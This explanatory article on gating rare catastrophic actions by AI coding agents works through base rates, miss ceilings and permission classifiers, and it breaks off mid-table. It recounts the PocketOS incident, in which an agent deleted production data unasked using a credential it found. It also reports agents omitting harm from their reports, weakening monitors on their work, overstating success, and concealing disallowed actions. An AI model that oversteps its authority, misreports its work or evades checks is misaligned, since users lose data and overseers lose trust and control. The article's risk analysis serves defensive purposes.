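# Base rates and error rates: when an AI agent's own judgment of stakes can gate rare catastrophic actions

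## What it means for an agent to gate its own dangerous actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which software tools to use and then acts on what they return. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds reported agent accidents as offline tests, uses roughly this definition. In each use of a tool, or tool call, the model writes a request, such as a shell command or a message to a web service, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. A coding agent runs commands on a developer's machine, an email assistant sends and deletes messages, and an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet signs transfers. Most of these calls are harmless, but a few could do irreparable damage.

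A gate is a check between an agent's request to take an action and the execution of that action. It lets the action proceed, blocks it, or passes it to a person. The simplest gate passes everything to a person. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, works like this by default and asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and pay less attention as they approve more of them, which is partly why the company built the alternative it describes. Developers would like a gate that stops only the actions that matter, and a language model, perhaps the same one that proposes the action, is an obvious candidate for identifying them.

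How good such a gate has to be depends on the worst actions it might let through. A catastrophic action here means one that nobody authorised and that does severe harm nobody can undo in practice. Operators have to decide what counts as severe for each deployment. Most companies would count the loss of a customer database, but almost none would count a lost afternoon of work.

### Three judges of stakes

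A gate can stop dangerous actions only if something first estimates how much harm each proposed action could do. Three arrangements for this are easy to confuse, and they fail in different ways.

An agent can judge the stakes of its own actions as it works. Developers give it a rule, such as asking before any destructive step, and rely on it to notice when the rule applies. In a stricter version, the agent rates the stakes of every tool call, and ordinary software halts any call rated above a set threshold. In both versions, the agent judges an action during the same process that produced it, and with the same beliefs about the situation.

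A developer can also ask the same model to judge the action in a second call, where the context can differ. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares risk ratings of identical actions under different framings. Models often rated an action as less risky when asked in the conversation where they had just taken it than when asked without that history. Telling a model that the action was its own had only a weak effect. The leniency was much stronger when the action appeared in a turn the model had generated. A second call that continues the agent's conversation is therefore likely to have the same bias. A call that presents the action without that history should avoid much of the bias, though it still cannot supply facts the model lacks.

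A permission classifier is a separate model call, with its own fixed instructions, that reads a proposed action and selected context, then allows or blocks the action. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approval, and strips out tool outputs because hostile text usually enters there. File reads and searches are allowed without going to the classifier, as are edits inside the project folder, which version control can reverse. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere all go to the classifier. Only these are gated actions, and the gate's error rates are measured only on them.

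Self-assessed stakes are a judgment of possible harm made by the acting agent or by another call to the same model. The permission classifier falls outside this definition, although the distinction is less clear when the agent and classifier run on the same model. The classifier is then another call to that model with stricter instructions, and it probably shares some of the model's blind spots.

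Most published error rates are for permission classifiers, including the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reports for a small set of real cases. One likely reason is that a classifier logs a yes or no that a researcher can mark right or wrong, whereas an agent that acts because it saw no danger leaves only the action. Evidence about how well agents judge the stakes of their own actions is therefore mostly indirect.

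### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The account of what followed comes from a post Crane published the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

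The agent ran into a credential mismatch and, without reporting it, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It searched for an API token, which is in effect a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to send a single deletion request with the volume's identifier, and Railway's interface executed the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup that Crane could then restore was three months old.

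Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the token and the call but differs about the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also kept disaster copies at another site. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on the Sunday that the company had recovered the data. A deletion made with the same call can now be undone for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

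It seems more sensible to count the deletion as a catastrophic attempt, even though it was later reversed, and to credit the recovery to a different safeguard. An agent that gates its own actions has to judge them before there is any outcome, and at that moment this agent was about to destroy a company's live data, unasked, through an interface that gave the customer no way to reverse it. The recovery depended on backup copies, and Crane says he had no assurance that they existed.

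The agent failed to gate its own action. Crane writes that both Cursor's standing instructions and his project's own rules restricted destructive commands that the user had not requested, but the agent had to apply those rules itself, and it did not stop. Some readers replied that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's answer, "Didn't give it access, it found it." The critics have a point, because the token should not have been within the agent's reach. Crane also has a point, because an owner's knowledge of what an agent can access may be badly out of date.

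Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by four causes, and the PocketOS case appears to involve the first two. In an overeager action, an agent trying to complete its task does something the user didn't authorise; one of Anthropic's examples is using a credential the agent happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far the damage reaches, as when it takes a shared resource for a test one. The other two causes are prompt injection, in which someone redirects the agent by planting instructions in material it reads, and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own.

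Honest mistakes are hard for an agent to catch by assessing its own actions. An agent that wrongly believes a volume belongs to staging will rate deleting it as low-stakes, because the false belief that makes the action seem reasonable also makes it seem safe. So an agent's ability to recognise danger in, for example, a list of alarming commands may be weak evidence that it would recognise the dangerous commands it would itself propose, since those are disproportionately the ones it has misunderstood.

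Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had acted, and got what he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, that it had verified nothing, and that "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it". This may not be an accurate record of the agent's judgment at the time. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an explanation comes from a separate, later computation that starts from the answer already given. Nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever drove the decision, and it may simply produce a plausible story. By then the agent had also seen its founder's question and knew the outcome.

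Experiments give investigators further reason not to read much into whether an agent expresses remorse. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to guess an author's age, then revealed the right answer and asked for an explanation. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the one most affected by it. By contrast, in Wang and colleagues' reconstructions of accidents, the closing message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

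The PocketOS confession is consistent with at least three explanations. The agent may never have considered the consequences, may have considered them and rated them low, or may have rated them high and gone ahead. A gate that relied on the agent's own rating would have stopped the call only in the last case. What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of which explanation is right than what it confesses afterward. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to check whether the agent's text named the hazard before the harmful step. It did not in any of the 164, although tool output had already revealed the hazard to the agent in 64 of them.

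That finding is some evidence that the agents saw no serious danger, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because a count of harmful sessions leaves out every session in which an agent noticed the danger and stopped. The replications also didn't require the agents to rate the stakes of each step, and a model that doesn't mention a hazard on its own might still flag it if asked directly.

### Counting a gate's decisions

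A gate can err by stopping a harmless action or by allowing a catastrophic one, and it is correct when it allows the harmless action or stops the catastrophic one. Suppose it handles 10,000 actions, 10 of them catastrophic. That number is implausibly high, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Gate stops the action | Gate lets the action run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic action | 8 (catches) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
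| Acceptable action | 100 (false alarms) | 9,890 (correct passes) | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of actions reaching the gate that are catastrophic (here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%). The **miss rate**, or false-negative rate, is the share of catastrophic actions that the gate lets through (2 in 10, or 20%). The **false-alarm rate**, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that the gate stops (100 in 9,990, or about 1%). **Precision** is the share of stopped actions that are catastrophic (8 in 108, or about 7%).

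These rates have different denominators. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate each describe how the gate treats one kind of action, so neither changes merely because catastrophic actions become rarer, but precision falls. If only 1 action in 10,000 were catastrophic, the same gate with the same error rates would still raise about 100 false alarms and would catch 0.8 catastrophic actions on average, so its precision would be below 1%.

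The **threshold** is the level of suspicion above which the gate stops an action. Lowering it moves both dangerous and safe actions from the "lets run" column to the "stops" column, so misses fall and false alarms rise. A gate that answers only yes or no also has a threshold, set by the wording of its instructions. For example, Anthropic's classifier first checks each action with a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking. Flagged actions then get a slower check with written-out reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

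The table has no row for an action that is unauthorised but repairable, such as deleting a code branch that a colleague can restore. Stopping such an action is hardly a false alarm, but allowing it wouldn't be a catastrophe either. This affects how to read published figures such as Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which covers overeager actions that employees refused or reviewers flagged later. There is no reason to assume that all of those actions were catastrophic, or that a gate would miss the catastrophic ones at the same rate.

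### A deployment to calculate with

If a company has 500 developers and each developer's agent sends 200 actions to the gate every working day, the total is 100,000 gated actions a day, or 25 million in a year of 250 working days. A deployment's **exposure** is the number of gated actions in a stated period.

Suppose also that one gated action in a million is a catastrophic attempt, which gives an average of 25 attempts a year, and that the company will tolerate one catastrophic action getting past the gate in ten years. Both figures are assumptions. The PocketOS incident proves that such attempts happen, but a base rate can't be estimated from an incident report without a count of the uneventful actions too. The tolerance is a choice about risk, and a hospital would presumably choose differently from a games studio. Together with the exposure, the two assumptions determine the **miss ceiling**,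 the highest miss rate that keeps harm within the company's tolerance.

These quantities make rare catastrophes hard to gate. At 25 million actions a year, a one-in-a-million event happens about every two weeks, and since any one of them could be ruinous, the gate must miss very few. Yet acceptable actions outnumber catastrophic ones by about a million to one, so nearly everything the gate stops will be harmless unless its false-alarm rate is tiny, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to start approving actions without looking. Rarity also makes the gate hard to test. Showing that it misses fewer than one catastrophic action in several hundred requires trying it on several hundred realistic ones at the very least, and this company would need more than a decade to produce that many by accident.

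## Estimating how often catastrophic actions are attempted

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of catastrophic attempts by AI agents, so the figure of one per million gated actions is a guess that field data can only partly check. The nearest published figures range from about ten per million to several thousand per million, and most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. An operator estimating a rate for its own deployment must likewise decide how severe an action has to be to count, whether to include actions that somebody stopped in time, and what to divide the count by.

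### Where to set the severity cut-off

The choice of severity cut-off can change the estimated rate by orders of magnitude. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and had a model grade the damage. They found 1,361 cases where the damage was easy to reverse and 11 where it was hard to reverse. Lowering the cut-off by one grade to include the easily reversed cases therefore raises the rate by a factor of more than 100.

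"Hard to reverse" is still a fairly low bar. In one of the 11 cases, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. In others, agents rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work, or downgraded core packages in an environment for training models. Somebody could lose days of work to these actions, but few companies would call them catastrophic.

A more useful cut-off specifies which assets are harmed and how far the damage spreads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a harm scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible slip such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is production-level harm such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A second scale from 0 to 10 records how explicitly the user asked for the action. An operator needs both scales,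 because a developer who tells an agent to drop an old production table has authorised the deletion, but the same command would be a catastrophic attempt if the agent issued it without being asked. The 500-developer company would probably want its cut-off a little above 7, at irreversible loss or exposure of customer data, because it could restore a few deleted rows from a backup.

### Attempts, harm and the choice of unit

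An attempt is a catastrophic action that an agent sends to the gate, whether or not any harm follows. Incident reports mostly record harm, so they leave out attempts that a gate or a person stopped. Anthropic describes one such attempt at its own offices, in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran, so a count of completed harm would omit this attempt.

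If a gate misses 20% of attempts, there are on average five attempts for every completed catastrophe. An operator who used the number of completed catastrophes as the base rate and multiplied it by the gate's miss rate to predict future harm would count the gate's effect twice.

Retries, by contrast, can inflate the count. A blocked agent usually looks for another way to proceed, and auto mode hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so one misunderstanding could put several blocked attempts in the log. Counting only the first attempt is cleaner, since the retries happen only because the gate intervened. Retries still affect how much harm gets through, because each one is another chance for the gate to wrongly allow the action.

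The base rate is a share of gated actions, but field studies mostly report rates per session, and companies tend to think about tolerable harm per year. *TraceLab* (2026) divides coding agents' work into sessions, the user's requests within a session, and the steps an agent takes to fulfil each request. A step is one call to the model plus any tool calls it produces, so a rate per model call is close to a rate per action only if each model call produces about one tool call. This seems roughly true in practice. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues found nearly one tool execution per model call in a large sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026.

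If each gated action has a probability *p* of being catastrophic, the chance that a session of *n* gated actions contains at least one catastrophic attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *n* × *p* is small, this rate per session is almost exactly *n* × *p*.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, containing 2 million tool calls, or about 110 a session. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands, which Claude Code's gate checks. The next most common were file reads, edits and searches, most of which the gate skips. Fifty gated actions a session is therefore a reasonable round value of *n* for this population. It may be too high for others, since Liu and colleagues' sample averages 59 model calls a session, about half the number of tool calls in *SWE-chat*.

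With 50 gated actions a session and a base rate of one per million, one session in 20,000 contains a catastrophic attempt. Each developer in the example sends 200 gated actions a day, or four sessions' worth, and would encounter one attempt in about 20 years of work. The company would encounter 25 a year. It could therefore have a serious problem even if nearly every developer could truthfully say that their agent had never attempted a catastrophic action.

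The assumed 200 actions a day seems plausible for regular users. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, or four hours a day over a five-day week, so 200 actions a day is slightly less than one a minute.

### What field studies have counted

The largest sample comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from its public API, the interface other firms' software uses to access its models. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. At that rate, the 500-developer company's agents would take 200,000 irreversible actions a year, or between one and two per developer every working day.

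The 0.8% figure counts irreversible actions regardless of severity or authorisation, so it covers many actions that are not catastrophic. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless and usually wanted. Anthropic also cannot tell whether an action, such as a financial trade ordered by Claude, really took place, so the sample contains an unknown number of simulated actions. The company cannot reliably link API calls into sessions either, so it would miss a series of individually harmless calls that together did serious damage.

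Anthropic's August 2026 analysis handles severity much better, but it has no usable denominator because it covers only Claude Code sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged for review. The sessions were from May and June, and all came from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded them for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

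The 6.3% rate of production-level harm applies only to manually approved sessions that the pipeline flagged. The rate for all manually approved sessions also depends on the share that the pipeline flags, which Anthropic does not give. If the pipeline flags one session in 1,000, the rate is about 6 in 100,000 sessions, or 1.3 per million gated actions, assuming 50 gated actions per session. If it flags one in 100, the rate is 13 per million actions, and if it flags one in 10,000, about 0.13 per million. Any harm in unflagged sessions would add to these rates. The comparison between manual and auto mode is also uncertain, because it assumes that the pipeline flags sessions in the same way in both modes.

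Tang and colleagues provide a better basis for estimating the rate, because their sessions were not selected for signs of trouble. Those 20,574 sessions included 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage, or about one per 1,900 sessions. If each session had 50 gated actions, that is about 11 cases per million actions. Many of the sessions took place in code editors rather than terminals and may have been shorter. At 25 gated actions per session, the rate would be about 21 per million.

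This rate overstates catastrophic attempts because most of the 11 cases were not catastrophic. But it also leaves some out, because Tang and colleagues could find only damage that a developer complained about in the log, not damage that a developer quietly repaired or discovered after the log ended. On a sample of 100 episodes, the model's severity grades matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. With 11 cases among 16,118 episodes, a handful of grading errors could double the rate or halve it.

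SWE-chat does not report how many actions were destructive, but the research organisation Transluce has searched the same sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. Its *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* finds severe cases of "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens checks on its work without permission, in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, and severe cases of overstated success in 1.8%. If catastrophic attempts were as common as severe monitor evasion, there would be 380 per million gated actions, or 9,500 a year in the example.

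Transluce's definition of "severe" explains most of the difference. A case qualifies if its consequences are serious, such as destructive actions that are difficult to reverse, or if the conduct is flagrant. In one case rated severe, an agent invented about a dozen product decisions, attributed them to the user and committed them to the project as a record. The damage was one bad document, which the agent reverted when the user objected. The case may be good evidence about an agent's honesty, but it involved no catastrophic action for a gate to stop.

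Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports a much lower rate of another kind of misconduct. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of that model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. That is fewer than ten per million interactions, and an interaction may involve many actions. The rate doesn't measure how much harm the actions did, and it excludes honest mistakes, which may well be the more common cause of a lost database.

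### Why benchmark harm rates are not base rates

Benchmarks produce far more harmful actions per session than any of these field studies, mostly by design. The base rate in a deployment is how often an agent meets a hazardous situation multiplied by how often it then does the harmful thing. Benchmark designers push the first rate as close to 100% as they can, since they would learn little from sessions in which nothing could go wrong. Wang and colleagues, for instance, rebuilt situations in which agents had already caused accidents.

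Suppose an agent does the harmful thing in 40% of a benchmark's staged hazards. If it does so equally often in real ones, the base rate at a company is one per million gated actions when a comparable hazard comes up once in 400,000 actions, and 100 per million when it comes up once in 4,000. The benchmark score is the same in both cases. A benchmark can still help an operator who already has an estimate of the base rate. If a new model does the harmful thing twice as often as the old one in the same staged hazards, the operator has a reason to double the estimate until it has field data.

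### Estimating a rate from a few incidents

A company can also estimate the rate by dividing its own incident count by its exposure. Because the counts are so small, the estimate should be reported with an uncertainty interval. If catastrophic attempts occur independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing exactly *k* when the expected number is μ is e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!.

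The usual 95% interval contains the values of μ that are plausible given the observed count. The upper limit is the μ at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the μ at which the observed count or a higher one would have the same probability.

With no incidents, the upper limit solves e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 3.69, or 0.15 per million over 25 million actions. With one incident, the upper limit solves e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives 5.57, and the lower limit solves 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives 0.025.

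| Incidents in 25 million gated actions | 95% interval for the expected number | Estimated rate per million | 95% interval for the rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 | 0 to 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.12 | 0.025 to 0.35 |

A year without an incident is compatible with an average of more than three attempts a year. One incident in a year leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of more than 200, and three still leave it uncertain by a factor of 14.

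Real incident counts probably vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because incidents cluster. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with some misalignment between developer and agent, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of misalignment, compared with 34% otherwise. Most of that misalignment was minor, but dangerous actions could easily cluster too, for example if every agent that reads a misleading configuration file makes the same mistake. If they do cluster, the intervals in the table are too narrow.

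### Attempts that nobody records

Every interval in the table lies well below one per million. A company that recorded three incidents in a year, and trusted its log to be complete, should conclude that the rate is at most about one in three million.

A company's incident log probably undercounts attempted catastrophic actions. Some attempts fail because the agent lacks a permission, and nobody looks at the error message. Others end when a user steps in. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted agents in about 4.5% of turns, and some of those interruptions may have prevented something dangerous without anyone realising it. When harm does occur, the company may record it as an ordinary outage or blame the employee whose credentials the agent was using.

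If a log captures a share *c* of all attempts, the estimated rate is the recorded count divided by *c* times the exposure. With three recorded incidents and a log that captures one attempt in eight, the company had about 24 attempts, or just under one per million. The interval is also eight times as wide, running from 0.2 to 2.8 per million. This interval treats the one-in-eight share as known.

A gate makes it easier to estimate how often agents attempt catastrophic actions, because it records attempts that would otherwise leave little trace. If reviewers judge 20 of a year's stopped actions catastrophic, and the gate misses 20% of catastrophic attempts, the agents made about 25 attempts. This calculation requires the gate's miss rate, which is also hard to establish.

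Searching twice avoids that problem. Suppose the gate stops 10 catastrophic attempts, a separate review of the agents' full logs finds 12, and 6 appear in both sets. The review found 6 of the gate's 10, or 60%, so its 12 are perhaps 60% of all attempts, which would make the total 20. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. The estimate assumes that the two searches miss attempts independently, which is probably false here. An action that looks innocent will tend to escape both the gate and the reviewers, so the true total is likely to be above 20.

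### Why the rate does not stay put

A company that changes its agent's model in effect starts a new count. If it changes models every six months, each one runs for only 12.5 million gated actions, and a period without incidents puts the upper limit at 0.3 per million instead of 0.15. Older data still help if the models behave alike, but the trends Tang and colleagues found give some reason for caution. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment per user turn declined overall, but violations of developers' explicit constraints made up a growing share of the remaining misalignment, so an agent could be getting better at writing code but no better at staying within its authority.

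Permissions probably matter at least as much. An agent cannot delete production data it cannot reach, although the PocketOS case shows that an owner may not know what an agent can reach. In Tang and colleagues' data, damage caused by agents reached systems outside the project in 7.8% of cases in terminal sessions and 1.6% of cases in code editors. This is probably because agents in terminals do more deployment work and call more outside services.

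A company-wide average can hide such differences. If 25 of the 500 developers hold production credentials and their agents make nearly all of the 25 attempts a year, the rate is about 20 per million for those developers and close to zero for everyone else.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to attempt a catastrophic action, which the session formula already takes into account. They may also raise the rate per action, if agents lose track of instructions from early in a task. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.3% of episodes to lost context, though they don't report how this varies with task length. The longest tasks are getting longer. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. An estimate from last year's short, supervised tasks may therefore be too low for this year's overnight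 ones. A count of accidents also leaves out attempts that an attacker causes on purpose.

### A working rate of one per million

Tang and colleagues' data suggest between 10 and 20 cases of hard-to-reverse damage per million gated actions. If one case in ten was catastrophic, and the logs captured most such cases, the rate of catastrophic actions is between one and two per million. Nobody has measured either fraction, so one per million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At that rate, 25 million gated actions a year would include about 25 catastrophic attempts.

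The rate could plausibly be about ten times higher or lower. At ten per million, the company would face 250 attempts a year, which could happen if the logs captured only a small part of the damage or if many of its agents had access to production systems. A rate of 0.1 per million, or two or three attempts a year, seems more likely where agents work mostly on test systems with narrow credentials.

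Liu and colleagues' Copilot sample gives some reason to take the low end seriously. It contains 761 million model calls from one month. If about 45% of the resulting tool calls would go to a gate, a rate of one catastrophic attempt per million gated calls implies about 340 attempts in the sample. Public reports of accidents as bad as the one at PocketOS are far less frequent. Human approval, failed commands, companies not disclosing accidents, and the many users whose agents can't access anything valuable could explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

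A company without good data of its own would still do better to plan for a rate above one per million than below it. Too high an estimate makes the gate stricter than necessary, but too low an estimate may lead the company to accept a gate that lets through several times as many catastrophes as it meant to tolerate, and it could take years of incidents to discover the error.

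## Calculating the highest miss rate the gate may have

An operator can calculate the miss ceiling from its exposure *N*, its base rate *p* and the number of undetected catastrophes it will tolerate, *T*. The gate receives *N* × *p* catastrophic attempts on average. If its miss rate is *m*, it lets through *N* × *p* × *m* of them. To keep that number at or below *T*, the operator needs

*m* ≤ *T* / (*N* × *p*)

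with *N* and *T* covering the same period.

The 500-developer company expects 25 attempts a year, based on the rough estimate of one per million gated actions. It tolerates one undetected catastrophe in ten years, so *T* is 0.1 a year. The highest miss rate its gate may have is therefore 0.1 / 25, or 0.4%, which is one miss in the 250 attempts expected over ten years. A gate with a miss rate of 17%, which Anthropic measured on a small set of real overeager actions, would let through about 4.25 catastrophes a year, more than 40 times what the company tolerates.

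### What "one in ten years" permits

The chance of at least one undetected catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*N* × *p* × *m*). At the maximum miss rate of 0.4%, the chance is 9.5% in any one year and 63% over ten years. At a miss rate of 17%, it is 98.6% in the first year.

Managers who agree to "one in ten years" may not realise that they have accepted a 63% chance of a catastrophe within the decade. To be 95% sure of avoiding one for ten years, they need the expected number to be about 0.05 instead of 1. The ceiling on the miss rate then falls to 0.02%, or about one miss in 5,000 attempts. An operator should therefore decide whether it means an average of one catastrophe per decade or a 95% chance of none before it compares any gate with the ceiling.

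The exponential formula holds only if attempts occur independently at a constant average rate and missing one attempt doesn't make the gate more likely to miss the next. The expected number of undetected catastrophes doesn't depend on independence, but the probability of having at least one does. Suppose misses come in groups of five, because five agents read the same misleading configuration file and the gate misjudges all five of their actions. An average of 0.1 undetected catastrophes a year then means 0.02 groups a year. The chance of having any in a given year falls from 9.5% to 2%, but the company would suffer five at once.

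The 0.4% also has to cover every route past the gate, including retries. Under auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row, an agent that kept sending the same dangerous command would get three chances. If every agent did this, and the gate judged each try independently, the miss rate per try could be at most about 0.13%. This limit is probably too strict, since a gate that recognises a command as dangerous once will usually recognise it again.

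In a working year of 250 days, 0.4% is one day. If the gate is down for one day a year and the agents keep working, the company uses up its whole tolerance, even if the gate misses nothing on the other 249 days.

Developers can also switch the gate off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If that were true at the 500-developer company, and those sessions were as risky as the rest, about six of its 25 attempts a year would never reach the gate, so even a perfect classifier would not stop them.

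### Rarer attempts loosen the ceiling

At a fixed volume of actions, the rarer catastrophic actions are, the higher the miss rate the gate may have. The table varies only the base rate and keeps the company's 25 million gated actions a year and its tolerance of 0.1.

| Base rate | Attempts a year | Miss ceiling | Undetected catastrophes a year at a 17% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 250 | 0.04% | 42.5 |
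| 1 in 1 million | 25 | 0.4% | 4.25 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.5 | 4% | 0.43 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.25 | 40% | 0.04 |

A gate that misses 17% of catastrophic actions would meet the company's tolerance if fewer than about one action in 42 million were catastrophic. If fewer than one in 250 million were, the company would expect less than one attempt in ten years and could meet its tolerance without a gate.

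A gate that faces fewer attempts can miss a larger share of them and still let through the same number. People probably find this confusing because rarity does worsen the problems of false alarms and testing.

Because the base rate could be ten times higher or lower than estimated, the highest miss rate the company can accept could be anywhere from 0.04% to 4%. An operator choosing between a gate that misses 0.1% and one that misses 1% would need to narrow that range. A 17% miss rate is too high across the whole range, so the company doesn't need a better estimate of the base rate to reject such a gate as its only safeguard.

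If the company's agents take ten times as many actions at the same base rate, the ceiling on the gate's miss rate falls from 0.4% to 0.04%. A gate that works well can itself increase the number of actions, because developers give more work to agents that interrupt them less. According to Anthropic, team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). If gated actions rose by the same proportion, the ceiling would fall from 0.4% to 0.32%. An operator would do better to calculate the ceiling from the volume it expects in a year or two than from today's.

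Greater severity also lowers the ceiling on the miss rate, because it lowers *T*. A games studio might accept losing a database once in ten years, while a hospital might accept it only once in a thousand years. With the same exposure and base rate, the hospital's ceiling would be a hundred times lower.

### Whose tolerance counts

A tolerance of "one in ten years" gives very different maximum miss rates depending on whom it covers. The next table shows the maximum for one developer, for the company, and for a provider whose gate serves 1,000 companies of that size, all with the same base rate.

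| Who sets the tolerance | Gated actions a year | Attempts a year | Miss ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 50,000 | 0.05 | None needed |
| The company | 25 million | 25 | 0.4% |
| The provider | 25 billion | 25,000 | 0.0004% |

A developer expects one attempt in 20 years, which is already within the tolerance, so switching the gate off may be reasonable for the developer. The provider can miss only one attempt in 250,000. Its volume is plausible, since the GitHub Copilot traffic that Liu and colleagues sampled would alone come to about four billion gated actions a year.

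The provider could reply that its tolerance should grow with its number of customers. If each of 1,000 companies accepts one undetected catastrophe in ten years, the provider may let through 100 a year, and the highest miss rate its gate may have is again 0.4%. That is about two catastrophes a week across all customers, although each customer gets what it agreed to.

This argument is reasonable when only the company that accepted the risk bears the loss, but often others bear it too. When PocketOS lost its data, the car-rental firms that relied on its software lost their reservations, and presumably none of them had any say in what the agent could do.

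Aviation regulators set the tolerable failure rate at the level of the manufacturer. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large aircraft, says that a catastrophic failure must be so improbable that nobody anticipates one during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type, which means a rate on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. If a type flew 100 million hours in total, the expected number of such failures would be 0.1. An airline with five aircraft can't accept a higher rate just because it would probably never see an accident. The provider of a widely used gate is in much the same position as the manufacturer, because one design flaw reaches every customer.

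A shared flaw may also cause many losses at once. If an update disabled the provider's gate for a week, about 480 attempts would go through across its customers. Insurers worry about the same pattern. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a single model failure could cause thousands of correlated losses among unrelated policyholders, which would defeat the usual practice of pooling risks. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from one upstream failure.

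So a provider probably needs one limit on the average number of catastrophes, which can reasonably grow with its customer base, and a second, fixed limit on how many could happen together.

### How the ceiling compares with industrial safety standards

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants already use the same formula. A demand is an event that calls for the safety system to act, such as pressure in a vessel passing a set point, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system doesn't act. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) requires the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand to be at most the tolerable frequency of accidents. The demand rate corresponds to *N* × *p*, and the probability of failure on demand to *m*. In the paper's worked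 example of a valve system that protects a gas flare, the permitted probability falls from 0.5% at two demands a year to 0.05% at twenty.

The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by required reliability into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. Rausand gives the band for each level in *Reliability of Safety Systems*. The last column of the table shows the base rate at which the 500-developer company's miss ceiling would fall within each band.

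| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Base rate that puts the company's ceiling here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100,000 |
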